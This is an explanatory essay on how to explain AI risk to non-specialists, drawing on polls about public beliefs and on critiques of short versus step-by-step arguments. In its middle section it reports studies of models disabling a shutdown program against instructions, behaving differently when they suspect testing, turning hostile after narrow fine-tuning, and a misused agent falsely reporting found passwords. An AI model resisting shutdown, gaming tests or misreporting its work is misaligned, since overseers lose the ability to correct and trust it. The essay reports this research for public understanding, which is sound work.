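# Explaining AI safety to non-specialists: building shared understanding before discussing risk

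## What non-specialists already know and believe about AI

AI safety is the field of research and policy concerned with how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Part of the field studies existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Most people who will have some say in the matter, as voters, parents or employees, are non-specialists. Whatever their education, they don't work on AI or follow the debate about its risks. People who do follow the debate often fail to explain their worry to friends and relatives, and they disagree about how to do it better. Some would teach background facts before mentioning any danger, some would name the danger at once, some would begin with harms that people already see, and some would have a conversation instead of trying to persuade.

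Being concerned about AI is different from understanding it. A person can be frightened of AI without being able to say what might go wrong, or can follow the whole argument for AI risk and think it is mistaken.

Suppose a woman says over a family dinner that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and each of her relatives reacts reasonably to something she did not mean. Her father pictures the robots in *The Terminator* and smiles. Her brother remembers the chatbot that gave him the wrong opening hours last week, and doubts that anything so unreliable could do much damage. Her aunt has noticed that the heads of AI companies talk this way too, and takes it for advertising.

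She meant roughly that AI companies are trying to build systems that do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They train these systems on data instead of programming the behaviour line by line, and nobody yet has a reliable method of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A very capable system with the wrong goals might work against people and resist correction, especially if it is an AI agent, which takes actions with tools over many steps instead of only answering questions.

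### Why the sentence did not arrive

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the standard definition of common ground. A proposition is common ground when everyone in a conversation accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, believes that the others accept it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. On his account, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground. What is in the common ground need not be true, and a speaker can misjudge what is in it. The woman at dinner took it as settled that "AI" includes systems that plan and act, but her brother took the word to mean a chat window.

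The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people build common ground as they talk. Speakers look for evidence that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose, such as a nod, a fitting reply or a question, and revise the explanation when that evidence is missing. This check works less well in conversations about AI, because a listener who says "yes, it worries me too" seems to have understood but may be thinking of fake videos.

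Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, used the term "inferential distance" in his 2007 post "Expecting Short Inferential Distances" for the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the claim a speaker is making. He suggested that people underestimate this distance because their ancestors lived in small bands where nearly everyone knew the same things, so one step of explanation was usually enough. He did not test this conjecture, but his practical point does not depend on it. A listener who is five steps away and hears only the fifth has been given no reason to believe it, and will probably conclude that the speaker is odd. The argument the woman had in mind has at least three or four steps that were new to her family.

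People find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know, a difficulty that economists and psychologists call the curse of knowledge. The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral dissertation in psychology at Stanford, which Chip and Dan Heath retold in their book *Made to Stick*. Newton asked one group of people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and another group to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to get about half of them, but listeners got 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. Tappers cannot help hearing the melody in their heads, while listeners hear only knocks. The useful finding for explaining AI is that the tappers overestimated how much they had got across. The size of their error, a factor of twenty, is a poor guide to conversations about AI, because a tapped rhythm leaves out far more than a spoken explanation does.

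The cure for a wrong guess about the listener is to find out what listeners in fact believe, and pollsters have begun to ask.

### How people think a chatbot works

In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, 29% named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Nearly everyone (96%) had heard at least a little about AI. About half of adults now use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which draws on the same survey. Chatbots are therefore the most common starting point for a conversation about AI, and much of that conversation depends on what the listener thinks a chatbot is.

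The most detailed evidence on that comes from an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm. They published their raw data, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) gives a reanalysis of the knowledge questions. People did well on what a chatbot is for: 86% said that it writes and answers questions with text. They did much worse on what happens when someone types a question. The answers were:

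- looking up the exact answer in a database, 45%
- guessing which words should come next from learned patterns (the answer the pollsters counted as right), 28%
- following a script of prewritten responses, 21%
- a human in the background writing each answer, 6%

Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so 28% is close to no knowledge. But the wrong answers followed a pattern, with nearly half of people choosing the database and hardly anyone choosing the hidden human. Some who chose the database had some basis for it, since many chatbots can now search the web and quote what they find, and a person who has seen this could fairly call it looking things up.

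The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write, and 39% said the systems had read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% said people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 51% knew that "hallucination" refers to a chatbot making things up. Another 21% thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind.

Using the tools helped less than one might expect. Frequent users were more likely to know that the systems learn from text. But when asked what a chatbot does when it answers, only 27% of regular users chose the right option and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Users also did slightly worse than non-users on hallucination, 49% to 52%. In an earlier test of digital knowledge by Pew Research Center (2023), 32% of US adults knew that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce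 answers from word patterns they have previously learned. Pew also found that the share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, but the share who could say how it works apparently did not rise. The question was worded differently in the two polls, so the drop from 32% in the Pew test to 28% in the newer one is not by itself evidence that understanding declined.

These mistakes seem likely to get in the way of the safety argument in particular. If a chatbot looked up its answers in a database, somebody could delete the bad ones, and if programmers had written its rules, they could rewrite them. In either case, nobody would have to wonder what goals the system had learned, so the alignment problem could not arise. This is an inference from the content of the beliefs. Searchlight and Tavern did not test whether people who believe in the database find arguments about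 risk harder to follow.

### The right answer can mislead too

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) catalogues errors that people make about these models. He calls them folk theories, meaning informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology, and finds something true in each.

| Misconception | What is true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
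| A language model is just autocomplete, or a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without meaning | Its basic training does consist of predicting the next piece of text | Developers train it further, give it tools and turn its outputs into actions |
| It produces the average of the internet | It learns which continuations of a text are likely | Prompts and settings decide which continuation appears, so blandness is a product choice |
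| It only memorises its training text | Models do repeat some passages word for word | They also recombine what they have learned into new text |
| It remembers everything about the user, or nothing | The model itself does not change as people chat with it | The product around it may keep separate records |
| Safety training is a filter that one could take off a neutral core | Products may also carry separate filters | The training alters the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills |
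| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It does many tasks competently without a human-like mind | Competence at a task and agency are different properties |

Lin conducted no survey, so the table shows which errors circulate but not how common they are. Lin cites user studies in which people confused generating text with searching for it, which fits the 45% who chose the database. Researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too, alongside their technical knowledge, and Lin finds traces of them in academic publishers' AI policies.

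The pollsters' right answer in the first row of the table is incomplete as a correction for the public. "It guesses which words should come next" accurately describes each step of a chatbot's output, but a listener who learns only this will think of it as "just autocomplete" and can easily dismiss the whole subject, because autocomplete does not sound dangerous. The explanation also needs to cover the system around the model. A developer can treat some of the model's output as commands (run this search, edit that file) and feed the results back in as new text, so that the next prediction takes them into account. Lin points out that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though every step in it is still next-word prediction.

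Before speaker and listener can follow an argument about risk, they must share a baseline of facts about AI, and that baseline therefore has to include both halves. None of the polls above asked about the second half, so they don't show how many people could describe an AI agent, though it is quite possibly fewer than 28%.

The last row applies to the speaker as much as the listener. People who lack words for what a chatbot does borrow human ones. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by a research centre on news and technology, interviewees used "thinking" and "reading". People who use these words do not necessarily take them literally. In a September 2025 survey of 353 Americans, reported in the polling firm Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 47% said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has no intentions (the margin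 of error is nearly seven points). If listeners who share that view hear that an AI might "want" to avoid being switched off, they will probably object to the verb and not consider the claim. Lin advises describing what a system can do in functional terms and not treating fluent language as evidence of beliefs or desires.

### Concern is already common

In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 40% of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, 16% expected a positive one, and 31% expected equal positive and negative effects. While 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older adults do and were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with 48% expecting it to be negative.

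*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a survey of 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. In it, 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% must have felt both. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research, and matched to the national population by age, gender and region. They may well be more enthusiastic than the wider public, because 92.7% had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey of the UK for the BBC. The questions were also about chatbots rather than AI in general, so respondents who felt worried may have been thinking of problems such as bad medical advice. Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as health, law and elections, which is roughly how people would treat a machine that looks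 up answers.

People who work on AI appear to be less worried about it than the public. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, meaning academics and industry professionals who work on AI. Among the public, 83% judged AI's present effect on society to be negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. For the longer term, the figures were 77% and 51%. The respondents came through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and nearly a third of the public group worked in technology, so the 83% can't be taken as an estimate for any country. The gap between the groups is more believable than the levels, because an earlier and much larger Pew comparison also found experts more optimistic than the public. Loakman and Lin conclude that the public should become better informed about AI, but their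 survey compared opinions and does not establish that ignorance explains the difference. The two groups also have different things at stake on some of the questions, such as whether companies may train on copyrighted work without consent, which 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed.

None of this shows whether people worry about the same thing as the woman at dinner. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools and studies on reasoning, came closest to asking. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes how 403 Americans rated sixteen possible concerns in October 2025, from 0 for "not at all concerned" to 4 for "extremely concerned". Misinformation came first, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth and ceding control to AI seventh. Superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people in every domain and may act against them, came thirteenth.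 That rank is imprecise because the confidence intervals in the middle of the list overlap heavily. Only the top three concerns were clearly above the rest, and only the last, suffering by AI systems, was clearly below. Superintelligence still averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Because the survey asked about these concerns directly, the ratings don't measure how often people think about AI unprompted.

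In the same study, participants' ratings of how much they knew about AI did not predict how concerned they were. Self-ratings are poor evidence, since 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge, which the Searchlight figures give reason to doubt. But Clearer Thinking also ran an experiment in which about half of the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each concern and the other half saw a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text sketched a good part of the safety argument, including a system that resists being stopped because stopping would prevent it from reaching its goal. Across all sixteen concerns, the longer descriptions raised the average rating by 0.14 on the four-point range, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Travis M. takes this as a sign that basic information does little to change people's minds. That may be true of how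 worried they are, but the researchers did not ask whether those who read the longer text could afterwards explain how a superintelligent system might come to resist its owners, which is what the woman at dinner wanted her family to see.

Her aunt is probably already worried about AI, perhaps about fake videos or cloned voices on the phone, so trying to frighten her further would be wasted effort. She probably lacks a picture of how AI works that would help her make sense of the danger. In that picture, developers train an AI system rather than write it, and they have begun to let it act on its own.

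## The case for building shared understanding first

In *How/when should one introduce AI risk arguments to people*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a basic chain of points leading from "what is AI" to a non-trivial chance of existential risk this century. People who would build shared understanding first think such a chain exists but is too long to fit in one sentence. Most of the points are easy to explain, but the later ones make little sense without the earlier ones. A listener who misses one will either reject the conclusion or accept it for a wrong reason.

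Listeners who hear an alarming conclusion about AI without the reasoning behind it are quite sensible to reject it. People often hear alarming claims from those who are selling something or have joined a movement, and most of those claims are false. Ignoring predictions of the end of the world has been a good rule so far, and without the reasoning, listeners can judge a new one only by how much they trust the speaker.

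A listener who accepts the argument for the wrong reason is harder to spot, because the speaker seems to have succeeded. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) that compared how people interpret nonsensical answers from ChatGPT. People who had a background in computer science or used such systems heavily took a strange answer for an error and carried on. Novices thought the system had produced it of its own accord, found it uncanny and came away with a general fear of AI. That fear has little to do with the safety argument. It would probably fade as chatbots made fewer odd mistakes, but the woman at dinner is worried about a highly capable system that makes few mistakes.

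### The argument in six steps

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives ten lines of reasoning and notes that several describe the same catastrophe in different terms. A common version of the argument combines a few of them:

1. Developers train AI systems and do not write their behaviour line by line.
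2. Good behaviour in tests does not establish what a system will pursue elsewhere.
3. Many different goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. People find it harder to check a system as the system becomes more capable.
5. Competition discourages developers from slowing down to be careful.
6. If developers build systems far more capable than people before they can reliably give them the right goals, people could permanently lose control. How likely this is remains uncertain.

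The listener first needs to know that AI systems can now take actions. A programmer can ask an AI agent to fix a software fault, and it will search the files, change the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Spies can use the same abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported that a hacking group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The hackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Anthropic was describing its own product, and outside security researchers complained that the report contained too little detail for anyone to check.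 AI agents have improved since then, but even this early case shows that what the brother knows as a chat window can carry out a long series of actions on other people's computers with little supervision.

A listener who thinks that programmers wrote an AI system's rules will ask why they don't write better ones. The speaker can explain that programmers write the software that does the training, and that training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers look right. Nobody picks those numbers one by one, and nobody can yet predict from them everything the system will do. Because some listeners then imagine that developers have no influence at all, the speaker can add that developers can shape behaviour fairly well in the situations they train for, though the system may also learn other things.

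*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, shows that training can change a model's behavior in ways the researchers did not choose, even when they chose every training example. They took GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security holes. When they asked it about unrelated matters, about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were hostile or harmful, including some that recommended AI rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training examples said that somebody needed the insecure code for a class on security.

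AI Impacts lists the fair objection that people have long used and improved biological products without understanding how they work. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. Not understanding how something works doesn't prove that it is dangerous, so anyone arguing that AI is dangerous also has to explain what could go wrong.

Listeners usually reply that developers surely test these systems. They do, so it helps to explain what a test can show. Passing a driving test shows that someone can drive carefully with an examiner in the car, but they may drive differently alone. Similarly, an AI system may behave differently in situations that the test left out, or when there are signs that nobody is testing it.

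In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's model o3 not to hide information or break rules covertly. Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. However, the trained model wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also described models as increasingly able to tell tests from real use. These findings mean that good test results leave more doubt than they seem to, but a listener may hear the stronger claim that "the AI is secretly lying to us".

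**Resources and shutdown.** At this step, people think of *The Terminator*. They hear that an AI might resist being switched off and conclude that the speaker believes it is conscious, afraid or malicious. Nicky Case, who makes interactive explainers, corrects this impression with a story about an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It can calculate more digits if it takes over other people's computers, and none if it is switched off, so it holds hospitals hostage to prevent shutdown. The same reasons apply if the goal is to cure a disease or raise a company's profits. As Lin advises, the speaker can describe what the system does ("it takes steps that keep it running") without saying what it wants.

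Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested something similar in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown program to finish the problems, even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. In some set-ups, one model did so in up to 97% of runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the models they tested stopped doing this once they were told that shutdown took priority over the task. Schlatter's group found that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but did not always eliminate it. The models may simply have been resolving two conflicting instructions, which makes the result less sinister. The result still fits the step in question, because a model can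 disable a shutdown program to finish a task without having a survival instinct.

Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, objects that intelligence is separate from the urge to dominate. The pi story doesn't depend on that urge, but it does depend on a system that pursues one goal persistently across many situations. A system that does a small job and stops has little use for extra computers. It is better to argue about whether developers will build persistent systems, and the commercial demand for agents that work on their own for long periods suggests that they will.

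People can shut down an AI system only if someone notices a problem, persuades others that it is one, and is willing to do without the system. Explaining this helps answer listeners who say, as they often do, that someone can always pull the plug. An editor can check a page of prose in a few minutes, but not ten thousand lines of code produced in a few hours, and will probably ask another AI system to check the code. AI Impacts describes how people could lose control without any rebellion by AI systems. They might hand over most decisions because AI systems decide better, or events might move too fast for them to make real choices.

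Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure part of this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). Weaker models oversaw stronger ones in four games, and the researchers estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher on a chess-like scale. In chess, the stronger player scores about ten points out of eleven with that gap. The estimated success rate was about 52% in a debating game but only 9 to 14% in the other three, one of which involved finding a deliberate flaw in code. Real overseers can have advantages that a game leaves out, such as several independent checkers. AI Impacts also points out that people already use software far superior to them at many tasks without losing power to it. It suggests that people might keep AI systems honest as they do companies, by tracking which ones deserve trust and making them compete for customers.

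**Competition.** The aunt at dinner thought that the heads of AI companies talk about danger to advertise their products. If they believed it, she might add, they would stop. She is missing the idea that a company head can believe in the danger and also believe that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. OpenAI put a version of this into policy. The April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make it only if it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The aunt still has a point, because a sincere warning can also be good for business. But a listener who decides that the company heads are simply greedy will expect better people in charge to solve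 the problem, even though they would face the same rivals.

The argument's conclusion is conditional, though people tend to hear it as "AI is going to kill everyone". Several things could prevent the bad outcome: progress might stall, governments might ban the most powerful systems, or researchers might solve alignment in time. Greater ability also doesn't always lead to the destruction of the weaker party. AI Impacts gives the example of colonised countries, most of which eventually regained independence. It also reports that the median member of various expert groups often puts the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at somewhere between 0.4% and 5%, but that none of these groups has shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. The speaker should say that specialists disagree, because a listener who has learned the conclusion as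 a certainty will drop it on meeting the first expert who doubts it.

### What happens when each step loses a few people

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of listeners accept each of the six steps, and that accepting one step is unrelated to accepting another. Then about 26% of listeners (0.8⁶) would accept all six. If better explanations raised acceptance of each step to 95%, about 74% would accept all six.

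In practice, whether a listener accepts one step is related to whether they accept the others. Some listeners trust the speaker or already distrust AI companies and tend to accept every step, while others tend to doubt every step. If half of the listeners have a 95% chance of accepting each step and the other half have a 65% chance, the average for each step is still 80%. But 74% of the trusting half and 8% of the doubting half would accept the whole argument, or about 41% of everyone. In the extreme case, the same 80% of listeners accept every step, so 80% accept the whole argument. The result can also be far lower than 26%. If different people reject different steps, six steps that each lose a fifth of the audience could lose all of it.

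The steps also build on each other. Someone who understands how AI systems are trained already has most of what they need to see why a system's goals are in doubt. An hour spent explaining training may therefore help them understand the later steps more than an hour spent on those steps directly.

The 26% illustrates how an argument can lose most of its audience even when no step is obviously weak, which is a reason to look for the particular step at which each listener drops out. It is not the probability that the argument is right, or a forecast of how many people will worry about AI, since many already worry for other reasons.

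### Finding what the listener is missing

*How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat from AI* presents a method based on this idea. It is a guide on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and its author claims to be good at convincing people in personal conversations.

The guide begins with three things to learn beforehand. The first is to notice what is going on in the other person, and the author recommends practising this through "circling", an exercise in which a group sits together and discusses what each person's words set off in the others. Participants say their guesses about each other out loud and often find out that they were wrong. Speakers should also be honest. They should use only arguments they believe, retract anything that turns out not to be quite right, and say openly if their worry rests mainly on trust in experts.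 Finally, they should know the subject well enough to handle questions that no script covers. One practice question is what would happen if a superintelligence succeeded in maximising the feeling of happiness in humans. (In the comments, the author agrees that the answer is roughly a world of artificially stimulated pleasure, and that nobody knows how to give a system even that goal.)

The conversation itself then goes as follows:

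- Work out what the person is missing. The guide assumes that the listener is smart and doubts the danger because they lack some fact or have not yet come across some inference.
- Listen, and keep revising that guess. If the speaker keeps repeating a point, something may have gone wrong, and it is time to pause and find out why.
- Say only what the person needs and wants to learn at that moment. The reasons that convinced the speaker may be useless to someone with a different background.

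In the invented conversation below, the brother has said that a chatbot that can't get a shop's opening hours right won't take over the world.

His sister had been about to explain superintelligence, but instead she asked him what he thought had gone wrong with the opening hours. He supposed that someone had typed in the old times and forgotten to update them. "Nobody typed them in," she said. "They train it on a huge amount of text until it gets good at producing likely answers, and a likely answer can be wrong." He said they should fix the program, then. She agreed that they could train it more and that this usually helped. "But there's no line in there about when shops close or what it's supposed to be aiming for."

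He said that a chat window wasn't aiming for anything. She agreed about the one he had used, but said a colleague had one that would work on a piece of software for an hour, changing files and running things, and report back when it had finished. He asked if it did all this without checking with anyone, and she said it would check if you set it up to. He asked what happened if it spent the hour doing the wrong thing. She said this was close to her worry, but with much better systems and bigger jobs, and asked how he would explain to someone what his sister was on about. He said, "They're giving work to something nobody wrote and finding out afterwards what it learned to do."

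She told him that developers train these systems and that some of the systems now act, each time in reply to something he had just said. She also had him put the point in his own words, which shows his understanding better than a nod does. But she never told him how bad she thinks the outcome could be, and he may go home thinking that she worries about unreliable software. Under the guide's advice, she could not leave this out for long. Its author expects AI to kill everyone unless something changes, and tells speakers who believe this to say it without hedging.

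The method's weak point is that it assumes the listener lacks information. Science communication researchers call this the deficit model, the idea that people doubt science or technology because they lack knowledge, and that supplying the knowledge will remove the doubt. Some people know all six steps and still reject the conclusion, because they expect alignment to be easier or progress to be slower. A speaker who treats every doubt as a gap in knowledge will keep explaining things to these people and learn nothing from them. The guide does advise speakers to consider whether they have misjudged the listener and to be honest about uncertainty, but it offers less advice on what to do when the listener turns out to be right.

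The guide also contains no record of how its conversations went. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot that works the same way, by inferring from people's questions what they are missing and supplying it. The evidence for the chatbot is ratings from a small number of users, which cannot show whether they understood the argument.

### What a short version leaves out

A speaker with little time will be tempted to shorten every part of the argument instead of leaving some parts out. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, a 2024 LessWrong post ("Yud" is Eliezer Yudkowsky), shows how this goes wrong. The post is based on its author's instincts and conversations with people outside the field, but readers can easily check its examples for themselves.

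One example comes from AI Impacts, whose summary describes training as "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors". People who already understand training will recognise it in this phrase, but others will know all the words and still not know what the sentence is about. The post's rewrite says that the computer learns to produce certain outputs and that people do not tell it how. The post is about avoiding the curse of knowledge, but its rewrite still suffers from it. A commenter objected that "outputs" is a programmer's word and preferred a version written by Claude, in which developers tweak a system until it does "what we want".

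Another example is a poster for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The poster was supposed to contrast an AI that only plays chess with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that is capable at many different tasks. The author's partner read it and concluded that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs. An AGI might make other AI systems, so the poster was not false, but that detail obscured the intended contrast.

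The third example is about apes. The caption in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins "An orangutan uses a stick to control juice" and goes on to describe how humans control the orangutan with complex tools and coordination. It continues with the question, "Should orangutans have felt safe inventing humans, if they had had the choice?" The post's author found this one of the strangest passages they had ever read. Few people use "control" in that way, and the stick and the juice are distracting. The rewrite uses a chimpanzee instead, which is more familiar and more closely related to us. It includes examples of how people use their intelligence to dominate chimps, followed by the question, "Are chimps better off because a more intelligent species than them exists?"

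The chimpanzee version is much easier to follow, but it leaves out the idea of *inventing* a more capable species. That idea makes the original orangutan question resemble AI, because people are choosing to build these systems. One commenter preferred the original for this reason. Another thought many people would reply that orangutans can't invent humans, and a third would have replied that orangutans didn't invent humans, since evolution is nothing like the way a company trains an AI system.

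Neither version explains why the more capable species would use its advantage against the weaker one. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) includes one reason, from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: two species will come into conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it. Both versions also leave out the objections to the argument. AI Impacts notes that human dominance may owe more to shared culture than to individual intelligence, and that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. A listener might therefore accept the chimpanzee comparison but be unable to answer a friend who mentions elephants.

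The post's author suggests testing a explanation of any length by imagining how a listener would summarise it if the explanation succeeded. If the summary would be "they think AI is like a clever ape", the short version has kept the wrong part.

### A baseline built at length

Nicky Case, who told the story about pi, instead explained the subject at length. *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* is a three-part online explainer, published between May 2024 and December 2025, with comics about a robot catboy maid. Case first corrects misconceptions, such as the idea that the danger depends on machines becoming conscious, and only then covers the history of AI, the problems and the proposed solutions.

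It explains training better than any one-sentence correction could. Case shows a drawing of a cat and asks what rules the reader used to recognise it. The reader might answer that a cat is a round shape with two eyes and two pointy ears, but Case then shows another drawing that fits those rules and isn't a cat. The reader could add more rules, but would then have to do the same for thousands of other objects. Readers who have tried and failed to write the rules themselves hardly need an explanation of why developers gave up on writing rules and began to train systems on examples.

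Readers can click on an unfamiliar term to open an explanation, so those who already know the term lose no time. There are also optional flashcards, because Case expects people to forget most of what they read within two weeks, which few people plan for when they explain AI risk in conversation.

Even a careful baseline goes out of date, and people who don't return to it will miss the corrections. In May 2024 Case wrote that image generators could not reliably draw four objects in the right arrangement, and used this to show that AI was bad at logic. By December 2025 they could, and Case added a note saying the passage was now false. Case also wrote in the 2024 introduction that current AI was no great threat to jobs or safety, apart from scams, and later added the news of AI agents breaking into companies and government agencies.

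### Will anyone listen for that long?

The most obvious objection is that hardly anyone will sit through all this. A drama teacher and trivia host who commented on the post about short arguments roughly estimated that, of about 100 people they saw regularly, perhaps 10 would understand the rewritten texts if they gave them twenty seconds of attention. The post's author found 10% believable and expected those people to have more influence on the future than most. That answer is poor if the aim is for voters in general to understand the issue, because it gives up on nine-tenths of them.

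A better answer is that people may look at a poster for only twenty seconds, but relatives and friends have years to talk. The invented conversation above would take about two minutes, and the next could begin where it left off. Another commenter similarly said that people don't have to understand on the first try if the speaker keeps adjusting to their replies. Most listeners are missing only some of the six steps, so the speaker doesn't have to explain all of them to everyone.

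This answers the objection for families but not for the public. Someone who has one such conversation every week reaches about fifty people in a year. People who will listen repeatedly are also more likely to be curious or fond of the speaker, so success with them is weak evidence that the method works with strangers. If governments make the important decisions about AI within a few years, a method that depends on patience may be too slow even if it works well.

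One way to save time is to use an argument that is easier to accept. A commenter on the same post suggested telling people that AI will let dictators rule without needing anyone's cooperation, because the audience already understands dictators. The commenter thought a self-improving AI would probably depose the dictator, but asked whether people needed to hear this "hard sell" if the easier argument led to the same policies. AI-assisted dictatorship is a serious danger, and a speaker who worries about it should say so. But if the speaker uses it in place of their real reason, the audience accepts the conclusion for the wrong reason, which this approach is meant to prevent. Someone who fears only dictators may be content for a democratic government to build the same system.

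The six steps also don't have to come in order, or before the conclusion. A speaker could state the danger in four sentences, then use the listener's questions to decide which step to explain. The LessWrong guide's rule about honesty supports this approach, because a speaker who is asked what she fears and answers by explaining how companies train language models will seem to be hiding something.

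## The case for stating the danger plainly at the start

Some people would have the woman at dinner name her fear straight away, in as few words as possible. *KISS AI Safety*, a short post for people in the field, takes its name from an engineers' motto, "Keep It Simple, Stupid". Its author thinks that insiders bury a simple claim under terms such as "instrumental convergence" (the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as money or computers), partly to show that they know the words. The whole pitch takes four sentences, roughly these:

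1. Big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines that are smarter than people.
2. Nobody understands how these machines work.
3. The evidence so far is that they lie, cheat and manipulate.
4. If that doesn't change, we will all die or lose control of our future.

The author has tried stating the danger first with non-technical people and reports that it works, but doesn't say what they understood or did afterwards. Starting this way still makes sense, because a relative who doesn't yet know what the worry is has little reason to sit through an account of how companies train language models, and can't tell which parts matter.

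### What the four sentences leave out

The pitch includes the first two steps of the six-step argument without supporting reasons, a hint of competition, and the conclusion. It leaves out the two middle steps: why many different goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and why more capable systems are harder for people to check.

The first sentence is the easiest to accept because it is about what companies are trying to build. The brother can agree with it and still think today's chatbots are useless. It mentions companies in the plural but doesn't explain why none of them slows down.

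"Nobody understands how these machines work" will sound false to anyone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, as 45% of Americans did in the Searchlight poll, because they will assume somebody understands the database. The claim is also too strong, since engineers understand the training process well. The pitch leaves out that developers train these systems and don't write their behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains this in one sentence in his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. With that added, the pitch is still only five sentences long.

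Only the third sentence mentions evidence, and it gives the listener something concrete. But "lie" could mean several things. The brother will probably think of the wrong opening hours, and the father will think of a scheming robot. The sentence also makes the danger depend on the systems' current behavior. When OpenAI and Apollo Research cut covert actions in their tests to almost nothing, someone who knew only this pitch would have had to conclude that the problem was nearly solved. The second step of the full argument, about the limits of tests, explains why that conclusion would be too hasty.

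The last sentence is at least conditional. But people also lie, cheat and manipulate, and nobody expects this to kill everyone. Listeners have to work out for themselves that a liar much cleverer than its victims is more dangerous, and many can. It's much harder for them to work out why such a machine would take control of anything, and the pitch doesn't explain why.

The post compares this with climate change, which the author thinks is harder to pitch because the speaker has to explain the greenhouse effect. The author bets that readers can't do that in four sentences, but a commenter did, explaining that carbon dioxide lets visible light through and blocks infrared. The sun's energy arrives mostly as visible light and leaves the Earth mostly as infrared, so it gets in more easily than it gets out. The temperature rises until enough heat escapes again, much as water rises in a sink with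 a half-blocked drain.

The commenter's aside shows what is wrong with the comparison. The four sentences explain a mechanism, while the AI pitch asserts a danger. A climate pitch of the same kind would be that companies burn enormous amounts of coal and oil, that this heats the planet, and that crops will fail if it goes on. People can follow that without having heard of infrared. Supporters of the short pitch could fairly take this as good news, because it suggests people can take a danger seriously without knowing how it works. But they would then have to accept that the pitch produces concern and leaves understanding for later. A voter with only the concern will find it hard to tell a useful AI law from a useless one.

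### "So, like the *Terminator*?"

People in AI safety tend to rush to say that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*. KISS argues that this wastes an advantage. Almost everyone already knows the idea of people building powerful machines and losing control of them, so the speaker can use it and correct a few details. There would be no robot skeletons, and the machines would be more likely to make a virus.

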